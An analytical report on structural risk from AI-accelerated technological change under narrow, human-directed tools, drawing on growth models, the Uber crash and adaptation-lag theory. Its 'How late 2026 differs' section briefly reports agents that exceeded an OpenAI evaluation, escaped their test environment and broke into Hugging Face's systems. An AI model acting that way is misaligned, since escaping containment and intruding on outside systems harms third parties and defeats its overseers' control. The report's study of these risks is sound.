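# Rapid technological change without general AI as a structural risk

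## The scenario and the kind of risk it poses

Rapid technological change without general AI is a scenario in the study of AI risk in which AI makes science and engineering advance several times faster than before, but every AI system remains a specialised tool that people operate. Most writing about severe danger from AI concerns machines that escape human control or people who use them for violence or crime. In this scenario, serious harm could occur even if the machines all work and nobody intends it, because new technologies could arrive much faster than laws, markets, professions and treaties can adjust to them.

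In this report, a *narrow tool* is an AI system that does a limited range of tasks and acts only within a task a person has set. *General AI* is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks and could replace them in those tasks. Researchers differ on how capable a system must be to count as general AI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) prepare for systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. That standard is much stricter than the definition used here.

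In the *tool-only world*, the scenario considered here, technology advances fast and all AI consists of narrow tools under human direction. *Human direction* means that people choose each tool's task, can stop the tool, and decide what happens to its output. This condition applies to each tool separately, so it doesn't limit how many tools there are, how many teams run them, or how quickly their results reach everyone else.

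### A picture of the tool-only world

Suppose biochemists use a system to design proteins. They enter the shape of a molecule they want to bind, the system returns candidate proteins, and they pick a few to make and test. A materials group uses another system to search possible crystals for ones with a wanted property, such as conducting electricity without loss. Mathematicians enter a statement into a theorem prover, which returns a proof if it finds one. A chip company uses a fourth system to arrange the components of a processor, and its engineers decide which layout to manufacture.

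None of these systems could do another's job, and none starts work without being asked. But progress in one field helps the others. Better chips speed up every search, new materials make better chips possible, and a theorem prover can check that a circuit computes what its designers intended. Results that would once have taken a generation might come within a few years.

Suppose the materials group uses its tool to look for a more sensitive magnetic sensor for hospital scanners, and the crystal they find also makes it possible to detect submarines from the air. Every government that hides its nuclear missiles at sea would have to rethink its defences while the biochemists, mathematicians and chip designers were producing surprises of their own. In this invented example, the operators are competent and have a good purpose, and the tool does what they ask, but the result still changes everybody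 else's situation.

### How late 2026 differs

Unlike the AI in this scenario, the general-purpose agents in wide use in late 2026 plan and carry out long tasks across many kinds of work, and their operators do not always direct them in the sense above. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents went beyond an internal cybersecurity evaluation that people at OpenAI had set. They got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

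Narrow tools also do not explain the current pace of AI research. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that progress in Anthropic's models has roughly doubled in speed, mainly because AI now does more of the development work. An AI system that takes over part of a research programme differs from a tool that answers a researcher's question.

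Evidence from 2026 is therefore less relevant to tools than to *adaptation lag*, the time between a technological change and a working adjustment to it in law, institutions, markets or norms. Kornbluh complains that the US administration has reversed earlier progress on AI testing while the technology speeds up. Rosman (2026), in *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences*, argues that governments are underestimating how soon AI could automate cognitive work, and urges South Africa to stress-test its economic policies and build its own capacity to evaluate AI. Both are opinion pieces by people who want governments to act, so they are weak evidence of how long the lag is. They do show what it looks like when institutions face a single fast-moving technology, whereas in the tool-only world the same institutions would face several at once.

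The scenario is worth studying because it isolates one cause of danger. In 2026 a disaster might come from a disobedient agent, a criminal, or haste, and it could be hard to tell afterwards which mattered most. The scenario excludes disobedient agents, so better *alignment* (getting AI systems to pursue what their operators intend) would not remove the danger that remains. The scenario is also relevant to people who doubt that general AI is possible, since it does not depend on general AI.

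### What the accident and misuse views leave out

Researchers long sorted the harms of AI into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a machine learning research agenda, did much to shape the accident category. It defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems", for example when designers specify the wrong objective. Misuse covers the use of AI for forgery, hacking and terrorism.

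Narrow tools can do harm with or without a culprit. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives the examples of a malicious expert using a model trained for biology to design a pathogen, and of cyberattacks at scale. Neither requires general AI, but both have a culprit, so they don't support the claim that a world with only narrow tools would be dangerous even without one. The article's example of machine translation comes closer to supporting it, because the technology has upended translators' work and taken some of it away without a malicious actor or a malfunction.

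Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe gave this kind of harm its usual name, structural risk, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They observed that people who view AI risks as accidents or misuse consider only the last step in a causal chain, which is the system that misbehaved or the person who abused the technology. Policy then concentrates on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous products, and punishment for offenders. If the chain is long, most of the opportunities to intervene come earlier. Their historical example is the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables may have hurried governments into war although the trains ran as designed.

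*Structural risk* is risk that arises because a technology changes the incentives and constraints people face, even if it works as designed and no one misuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest looking for it by asking whether the technology makes defensive preparations look like offensive ones, opens a gap between what is profitable for one firm and what is good for the public, or makes a contest look as if the winner will take everything.

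Their framework has two directions. One runs from AI to structure, and their main example is nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Suppose AI, combined with better sensors, lets a state track its rival's missiles, submarines and command systems closely enough to have a chance of destroying them all. The rival, fearing that it could lose its arsenal, has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive. AI would then have made war more likely, even if neither side used it on the battlefield. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that the plausibility of this scenario remains an open question. They also list less dramatic examples: markets that move towards monopoly because AI favours large firms, workers whose jobs machines do more cheaply, and privacy that erodes as data become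 easier to collect and sell.

Structure can also affect AI. Competition, career pressure or rivalry between states shapes how people build and deploy AI, and so produces events that look at first like simple accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. A military could thus know the accident risk well and accept it anyway. Competition can also improve safety, as when parents pay extra for a safe child seat and makers compete to supply one. The pressure against safety is strongest where the danger falls on people outside the transaction, or where the gains from winning are so large that competitors will risk their own safety as well.

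In the tool-only world, AI's effect on structure matters most. Much of this effect would come from what the tools help to invent, such as sensors, drugs and batteries, and comparatively little from the tools themselves. Structure's effect on AI explains why teams would keep using the tools at full speed even if many of them would rather go slower.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a counterfactual test to tell structure from agency. On the misuse view, harm would be much less likely if a malicious person had different motives or less access, and on the accident view, if an engineer were more patient or competent. A structural view rests on the assumption that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same whatever any single agent did. They draw a comparison with an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep can be more useful than asking which skier set it off. Six years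 later, Shah and colleagues included nearly the same test in their definition of structural risks. They define these as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

### The test applied to the 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash as an example of how structural pressures affect AI. Commentators first blamed the car's vision. Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) then reported investigators' preliminary findings that the sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact and that the automatic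 braking was off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that the engineers felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, complicates that account. According to the report, the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, but never a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded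 the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of false alarms. After that, it planned only a gradual slowdown, because its design ruled out hard braking when a collision was no longer avoidable.

The car, a Volvo, had its manufacturer's own emergency braking, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber and Volvo said the braking was switched off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank conflicting commands. These engineering reasons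 do not refute Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of career and market pressure, but they make it less complete than the two suggest.

The counterfactual test can be applied first to the operator in the driver's seat. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. On that reading, a change in one person's behaviour would have saved Herzberg, and the crash was an accident in the ordinary sense.

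But the test concerns the overall level of risk, which covers more than one evening in Tempe. Uber employed 254 operators there for 40 test cars. The NTSB described long visual distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the loss of attention in people who supervise a machine that nearly always works. The operator had completed that route 73 times with the system driving. With a different employee in the same seat, under the same thin supervision, the chance of a death on Tempe's roads would have been about the same.

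Uber as a company had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and the NTSB traced the contributing failures to an inadequate safety culture. The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* quotes the NTSB's chairman calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions". After the crash, Uber enabled Volvo's braking while its own system was driving, and the NTSB found that this reduced the risk. So one agent could have lowered the danger by itself, if a firm counts as an agent. At this level, the risk was structural only to the extent that market pressure had forced Uber's earlier choices. Uber's later reversal of one of those choices in the same market is evidence that it had an alternative, though a fatal crash and a federal investigation had meanwhile changed the consequences of carelessness.

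The NTSB faulted Arizona's Department of Transportation for insufficient oversight of testing. It also noted that there were no federal safety regulations for automated driving, which would have bound every firm at once.

The result of the test thus depends on whether "agent" means a person or an organisation, and on whether the question is about one event or the rate of such events. In the tool-only world, the agents that matter are mostly laboratories, firms and states, so the test is whether another would soon supply the same technology if one of them held back.

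### Disputes over the concept

People disagree about how much the word "structural" excludes. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argue that structure is primarily a way of examining any risk by looking at the incentives behind it. Accidents can have structural causes, as when developers have reasons to skimp on safety. Misuse can too, as when academic incentives lead researchers to publish a model that others then use for propaganda. If almost every risk has structural causes, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, or how much money should go to "structural risk" rather than other risks, but one can still ask how important the structural causes of a given risk are.

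The structural perspective brings two groups of risks to light. "AI risks with structural causes" matches Zwetsloot and Dafoe's direction from structure to AI. "Non-AI risks partly caused by AI" matches their direction from AI to structure, and these risks need not involve AI at the moment of harm. One of them is close to the tool-only world: AI speeds up research in hazardous fields such as biotechnology, and the results reach people who use them maliciously. Three others (insecure nuclear forces, cheap surveillance, and monopoly through economies of scale) need neither malice nor incompetence.

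This helps with the vagueness that Clarke and Whittlestone complain about. The case against the tool-only world can be limited to harms that would occur even with well-meaning people and working machines, instead of including every harm with an incentive somewhere behind it. That excludes Uber's disabled brake but keeps the insecure submarine. Clarke later wrote in the comments that the taxonomy was more confusing than useful, and that when things go wrong, the reason may be ill will, incompetence or incentives, and is often a mixture.

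Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to sorting existential risks from AI into only two categories, accident and misuse. These are risks of human extinction or something comparably final, and Krueger considers most of them structural, as climate change is. Krueger argues that calling a catastrophe an accident suggests nobody could have foreseen it, which excuses developers who should have known better. The term "misuse" suggests a supervillain, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world, while many people will accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal benefit.

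Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind plan, replied that the terms have the opposite connotations for deployed products. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds as though no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point about rhetoric, but still worried that without the structural frame people would conclude that developers need only be more careful, and would overlook developers' incentives to be less careful.

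Both seem partly right, and their disagreement is partly about wording. Harms in the tool-only world can have structural causes and still be someone's responsibility. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post pointed to the finer scale that lawyers use, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. Structural harms often belong in the middle of this scale. A firm that automates a trade knows that people will lose their jobs, though that is not its aim, and it may also know that a rival will automate the trade if it does not.

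In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024, revised May 2025), Kilian tries to turn the structural perspective into a classification of three kinds of cause. *Antecedent structural causes* are social conditions that come before a hazard, such as the norm among programmers of publishing their work openly, which can spread unsafe models. *Antecedent AI system causes* start with the technology, such as recommendation algorithms that alter public debate or surveillance that threatens second-strike forces. These two classes correspond roughly to Clarke and Whittlestone's pair. Kilian adds a third, the *deleterious feedback loop*, in which causes and effects reinforce each other. Companies rush products out to stay ahead, governments invest because rivals are investing, the investment intensifies competition between the companies, and distrust between states grows with each round. Kilian sees trust,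 power and incentives as drivers of all three classes, at every scale from the single firm to the world.

Kilian admits that the classification's starting point is partly arbitrary, because every interaction sets off others. The classes are also broad. The examples include malicious use of openly published models and careless release under competitive pressure, so the scheme does little to separate structural risk from the categories it was meant to supplement. Kilian does not show how strong the feedback loops are, and concedes that direct links between technological progress and conflict are tenuous. The feedback class is still the useful part for the tool-only world, because it describes how rapid technological change could accelerate itself even if no machine had goals of its own.

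Institutions now recognize this kind of risk but have not settled its boundaries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warns that the categories overlap. It defines systemic risks as those that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Shah and colleagues list structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes, but leave them out of scope because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply.

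### Harm from speed and harm at any speed

Some structural harms do not depend on the speed of technological change. Climate change is the standard case of a technology doing damage while working as intended, and fossil fuels would still have warmed the planet if the same emissions had taken twice as long. Similarly, if AI favours large firms through economies of scale, it can lead to monopoly whether the transition is slow or quick.

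One way to separate harm caused by speed from harm caused by the technologies themselves is to imagine the same inventions arriving over fifty years instead of ten. Harm that would shrink on the slower schedule comes from speed, and the rest would occur at any pace. Misuse, like structural harm, can turn out not to depend on speed. Kilian mentions a drug-discovery system that generated thousands of chemical-weapon variants in under six hours after people deliberately repurposed it, and such a system would be dangerous in any decade. The submarine sensor is a mixed case. If detection improves slowly, navies can build quieter boats, spread their forces or negotiate, whereas a sudden jump leaves one side exposed for a time. But if no countermeasure exists, a slower pace only postpones the harm.

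A little arithmetic shows what the argument from speed has to establish. Let *r* be the number of new technologies per year that call for some adjustment, and *L* the adaptation lag in years. In a steady state the number still without a working adjustment is

*N* = *r* × *L*.

If four such technologies arrive each year and society takes five years to adjust to each, there are always 20 that it has not yet adjusted to. If the rate *r* triples to 12 a year and the lag stays at five years, there are 60, even though institutions adjust as quickly as before. To keep the number at 20, the lag would have to fall to 20 months.

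But a larger *N* does not by itself mean greater harm. Each technology still goes five years without an adjustment. If each does a fixed amount of damage per year until the adjustment comes, and the damages simply add up, tripling the pace causes the same total damage in a third of the time, and brings the benefits forward as well. Speed makes the total worse only if some further condition holds. The harms might aggravate one another when they coincide, as in Kilian's loops. Legislatures and regulators might have a fixed capacity, so that a queue forms and *L* grows; Kilian's description of oversight bodies with limited technical capacity and fragmented jurisdiction suggests this. Or there might be a threshold, such as a war or a financial collapse, past which society cannot recover what it has lost. Much of the disagreement about the tool-only world is about whether one of these conditions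 holds.

Some people favour limiting AI to tools because they consider it safer, and doing so may reduce the dangers of general AI. The argument that a world with only AI tools would still be dangerous rests on four premises.

1. **Speed:** narrow tools can make technology advance several times faster than it otherwise would.
2. **Lag:** laws, institutions, markets and norms do not adapt quickly enough to keep up.
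3. **Harm:** the resulting gap causes serious harm that slower change would have avoided or reduced.
4. **Control:** human direction of the tools does not prevent that harm.

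## How fast technology can change while AI remains a tool

The severalfold speed-up that the speed premise requires is harder to achieve than it sounds, because research has many steps and a tool that finishes one of them in seconds leaves the others as slow as before.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a research project takes a time *T*, and tools remove a share *s* of it. The project then takes (1 − *s*) × *T*, so the speed-up is at most

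1 / (1 − *s*).

If tools remove half the time research takes, it goes twice as fast, and if they remove three quarters, it goes four times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires removing 90%. Beyond that point, small further savings make a large difference, since going from 90% to 99% raises the speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold.

Suppose a hypothetical project to find a better battery material takes 100 weeks: 10 to choose the question, 30 to calculate which compounds look promising, 50 to make and test them, and 10 to judge the results. A tool that does the calculations instantly shortens the project to 70 weeks, a speed-up by a factor of about 1.4. If the tool also picks candidates so well that the team needs only a fifth of the tests, the project takes 30 weeks, a speed-up by a factor of 3.3. Even if tools and robots did all the calculating and testing instantly, the 20 weeks of choosing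 and judging would limit the speed-up to a factor of five.

Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component can speed up a whole program. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies it to science and lists bottlenecks that more intelligence does little to remove. Experiments and data collection are limited by the speed of natural processes, telescopes and factories cost money, and someone has to verify that things work, for example through peer review or aircraft safety certification.

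In the tool-only world, people direct every tool, so the time they spend choosing and judging can fall a long way but not to zero. One person can tell a tool to screen a million compounds, and another tool can discard the obvious failures before anyone looks. Experiments are harder to speed up. A narrow tool may operate a laboratory robot, but that doesn't make cells divide or metal corrode any faster.

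The formula describes how long one project takes. A laboratory can also produce more by running projects at the same time, but then it needs more people to direct them, or people who can each direct more projects.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think a much larger speed-up is likely. In their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that AI could produce a hundred years of technological progress in ten. They illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb.

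Their argument compares the growth of human and AI research effort. The research effort of all human scientists grows by about 4% a year. Each year, the cost of running an AI system of a given ability has fallen about tenfold, and the stock of chips available to run such systems has grown about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends let the amount of AI work grow 25-fold a year, roughly 600 times as fast as the human effort. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but it dominates the total once AI systems together do as much research as all human scientists.

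To estimate how much research a century in a decade would take, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

Here *S* is total research effort, *A* is the level of technology, and *α* is a constant. The exponent *λ*, set at 0.75, reflects duplicated work: a hundred times as many researchers speed up research only about thirtyfold. The exponent *β*, set at 2.4, reflects how ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. With research effort growing at 4% a year, the equation gives technological growth of 1.25% a year, which is close to the historical record. For technology to grow ten times faster, research effort must jump about 21-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year, a roughly 600-fold increase over the decade.

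Even their conservative scenario goes far beyond that. In it, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The equation yields more than three hundred years of progress over those ten years.

Research needs laboratories and experiments as well as thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if physical inputs make up 30% of research and do not grow, the initial increase in thinking has to be almost four times as large. They therefore add a generous margin and set the requirement at a 10,000-fold increase. They also consider a less favorable equation, in which extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do but wait for experiments. Under that equation, a ten-million-fold increase in effort speeds up technological progress only about thirteenfold, which they concede makes the case less clear. They still think a century of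 technological progress in a decade is more likely than not.

### What remains if AI only assists

All of this assumes AI that can substitute for human researchers, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say at the outset. That assumption matters more than any of their numbers. If AI can replace a researcher, a new data centre in effect adds researchers, and research effort can grow as fast as the supply of computing. If AI can only assist, total effort equals the number of people multiplied by how much the tools help each of them, so more chips raise the total only if they make the tools more helpful.

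Their discussion of photocopiers illustrates the difference. The Xerox 914, which came out in 1959, saved researchers trips to the library, and Xerox's engineers could presumably use it to design the next copier a little sooner. This feedback faded almost at once, because a copier gives researchers only a modest, one-time gain in productivity. They observe that most new technologies are at best one-time multipliers of this kind. AI tools could do better if they kept improving, but each improvement would still depend on people using the tools.

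Their equation also shows how much the tools would have to help. The following table applies it to several speed-ups, each lasting ten years, and assumes the number of human researchers keeps growing by 4% a year.

| Speed-up of technology | Increase in total research effort over ten years | Increase in output per researcher | Share of research time tools must remove by year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
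| 2 times | 5-fold | 3.7-fold | 73% |
| 3 times | 13-fold | 9-fold | 89% |
| 5 times | 53-fold | 36-fold | 97% |
| 10 times | 620-fold | 420-fold | 99.8% |

These shares are higher than the simple formula suggests, because ten times as many results produce less than ten times as much progress when researchers duplicate work and ideas get harder to find. A tenfold speed-up across all technology looks out of reach with tools that people direct, since each researcher would have to do the work of 420. A threefold speed-up, which is about the least that "several times faster" can mean, would require each researcher to do the work of nine. That would be very hard to achieve with an AI assistant, though it is conceivable in fields where most of the work is calculation.

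Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies to the problem of slow experiments also apply if AI remains a tool. Researchers can reuse old data, and in fields such as materials science and biochemistry they can often replace an experiment with a simulation. Other replies do not apply, such as the suggestion of devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the best possible experiments, because that would require AI that thinks in place of people.

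They also mention Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a narrow tool that has already had an enormous effect on one step of research. AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, which they estimate would have taken millions of researcher-years to find by experiment. But AlphaFold mainly gives the final shape, and researchers still need experiments to learn much of what matters for a drug, such as how other molecules attach to the protein. If finding the structure took 5% of the time in a drug project, doing it instantly would speed up the project by about 5%.

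### The RAND model

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma of the American research organisation RAND models two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI consists of specialised systems that make people more productive but never replace them. In Agent World, AI systems can do any work that people do, at least as well, and can multiply. Sytsma presents the two as extremes between which reality may fall, and assumes that the agents are safe.

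Both economies follow the same basic rules. Output depends on physical capital and labour, and better technology makes labour more productive. Investment adds to capital, while wear and tear reduces it. Technology advances in proportion to research effort, but each advance takes more effort than the last.

The two worlds differ in who does the work. In Tool World, the labour force is entirely human, and research effort is the number of human researchers multiplied by a factor between 1.1 and 1.9 to represent the help they get from AI. In Agent World, AI agents join both the labour force and the researchers. Their number depends on how much society invests in computing, how quickly computing gets cheaper, and how many agents a given amount of computing can run. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, falling prices can make their number grow even faster.

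Most of the numbers about agents are guesses, as Sytsma acknowledges. Sytsma therefore used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. In each of 1,000 runs, the simulation drew a value for every uncertain quantity from a chosen range, then calculated both economies year by year from the same starting point.

The economy grew by an average of 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% without any AI. A minority of runs with explosive growth raised the average gap between Agent World and Tool World to 3.8 percentage points; the median gap was 2.6. By 2045 Tool World's economy was 3% larger than the economy without AI, and Agent World's was about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. Tool World did better than Agent World in about 2% of the runs, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

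At face value, this result counts against the speed premise. Productivity in the economy without AI grew by about 1.1% a year, so an extra 0.2 points means that technology advanced perhaps a fifth or a quarter faster, far from several times faster. But the result largely follows from how Sytsma set up the model, as Sytsma acknowledges. Tool World's growth is tied by definition to growth in the human population. The number of researchers grows by a little over 2% a year, and tools can increase the work they do by at most 90%, which amounts to assuming that tools never save more than 47% of research time.

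The ceiling comes from studies in which existing AI tools raised productivity by 14% to 60% in various occupations. It reasonably describes an assistant from the early 2020s, but the model assumes that the tools of 2045 will help no more than those of 2025. The tools also assist production only indirectly, through the technology that researchers develop. Sytsma's calculation therefore shows that tools with modest capabilities have small effects, but not whether much better tools are possible.

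A more relevant result from the same model is that growth rose only marginally in runs where agents made up less than a quarter of all researchers, but was much higher where they made up 90% or more. As in the bottleneck arithmetic, most of the gain comes from removing the last part of the human share, which is why the model implies a strong incentive to replace tools with agents.

### Speed limits between invention and use

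Faster research changes little until people use what it produces. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that widespread use will take decades, as it did with electricity and computers. They expect AI to remain a tool under human control, so their argument applies to this scenario more directly than most writing about advanced AI does.

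Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful applications, and both from *diffusion*, the spread of those applications through society. Different factors limit the speed of each. On invention, they note that researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they cite a study of more than a billion citations which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. Many more AI-assisted papers might therefore bring less progress than their number suggests. In *Could AI slow science?*, they also question the common view that AI will speed up science as it spreads through every stage of research.

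AI applications take time to build because developers have to learn from the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But the process took over two decades because each round had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the limits are even stricter where new knowledge requires experiments on people, as in drug testing or economic policy, since no society would let AI developers scale up such experiments at will.

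AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew.

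Habits and organisations delay the effects of new technology even where nobody's life is at stake. Electric dynamos had little effect on American productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

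That last figure is more than two years old, but later evidence is consistent with it. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, cites a survey of executives in which about 90% of firms reported that AI had made no measurable difference to their productivity over three years. Blekhman expects AI in science to follow the path of the computer, whose benefits took more than a decade to appear, and perhaps to do worse.

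The two authors still held their view in 2026, with some qualifications. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. Narayanan also acknowledged that AI abilities were advancing very quickly in software engineering and in AI research itself.

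Many critics reject the idea that AI will stay limited. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) reduces the dispute to whether AI can eventually do everything a person can do, only better. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply from 2026, also bases its argument on superintelligent AI. These objections don't apply to the tool-only scenario, which excludes such systems by assumption.

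The journalist Derek Thompson raises another objection, which does apply, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), a response to the original essay. He accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers could arrive quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, their newsletter named after the essay. They said their optimism about misuse depends on whether society builds good defences, and had never depended on slow diffusion. They acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology.

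The same is true of some users who mean no harm. The productivity gains from electricity required thousands of factories to change, whereas a sensor that can find submarines alters the military balance once a single state has it in service. Building and installing the sensor would still take time, and military procurement tends to be slow, but a rival may start to react as soon as it learns that the sensor works. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so the speed limits they describe offer little reassurance in the area where structural risk may be greatest.

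### Average growth and sudden change in one field

The growth models and the diffusion argument both concern technology or the economy as a whole, but a single field can change greatly with little effect on the whole. Suppose a field accounts for 1% of all research and tools make it ten times as productive. Total research output rises by only 9%, but everyone who depends on that field faces ten years' worth of change in a single year.

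Economic statistics can understate technological change even more. If a product becomes very cheap and people do not want much more of it, the industry that makes it shrinks as a share of the economy, so its rapid progress adds less to overall growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this as a complication for their estimates. Slow GDP growth, such as Tool World's, is therefore weak evidence that nothing important has changed.

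How much this matters depends on how speed would cause harm. If the danger is that too many new technologies arrive at once for regulators to keep up, progress has to speed up in many fields. This broad version of the speed premise has little support so far, because even a threefold speed-up would require tools to remove about nine tenths of research time. If the danger comes from crossing a threshold, as when one side suddenly loses its deterrent and a war begins, a jump in a single field may be enough. AlphaFold shows that a narrow tool can produce a jump in at least one step of research.

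### Computer-checked proofs and drug trials

Mathematics moved very fast in 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers written by one of its models on 372 open problems (Grossman, *Mathslopapocalypse*, 2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. By early December, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* was reporting two proofs of the "VP versus VNP" conjecture, a long-standing problem about how hard certain algebraic calculations are.

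The bottleneck arithmetic helps explain why this happened in mathematics. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can do much of the checking. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of an argument. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that the code compiled within hours, while a draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that draft at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

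These results show that machines can take over most of the steps between stating a theorem and confirming that it is true. Because Claude is a general-purpose system, they do not establish what narrow tools can do. But proving theorems is a narrow enough task for a specialised prover, so similar speed is plausible, though unproven, in a world where AI remains a tool.

People still had work to do. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers within a day and revised 14 more. Grossman recalls a mathematician in an obscure speciality saying that perhaps 20 or 30 people in the world could understand her work. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but if AI remained a tool, such small groups would still have to decide which results matter and what to do with them.

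Drug development is the opposite case, although some of the boldest forecasts are about medicine. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, but MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) treats this prediction cautiously. Even the optimistic MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be less explosive here than in mathematics or computer science, because researchers can't easily hurry human trials. If a new drug takes ten years, six of them in human trials, tools that cut the other four years to zero would make the process only 1.7 times as fast.

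AI tools could still increase the number of new drugs by picking candidates that fail less often. The same number of trials would then produce more drugs, though each would take as long as before. But the trials would give regulators, hospitals and competitors several years to prepare for each drug, whereas a result that needs only computation can arrive with hardly any notice.

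## Why laws, institutions and norms adapt more slowly

Several years' warning before a new drug reaches patients is useful only if somebody uses that time to prepare. According to the lag premise, people often don't adjust in time, and they don't adjust any faster when technology speeds up. People have proposed different versions of this idea over the past century.

### Cultural lag, the pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

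The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the broadest version, *cultural lag*, in *Social Change* (1922). Ogburn distinguished material things, such as machines and buildings, from the laws, customs and beliefs that people use to live with them. When the machines change first, people live for a time under rules made for conditions that no longer exist. One of Ogburn's main examples was industrial accidents. From about 1870, factory machinery injured American workers in large numbers, but injured workers still had to sue under legal doctrines suited to small workshops, and they often received no compensation. States began to pass lasting workers' compensation laws only around 1911.

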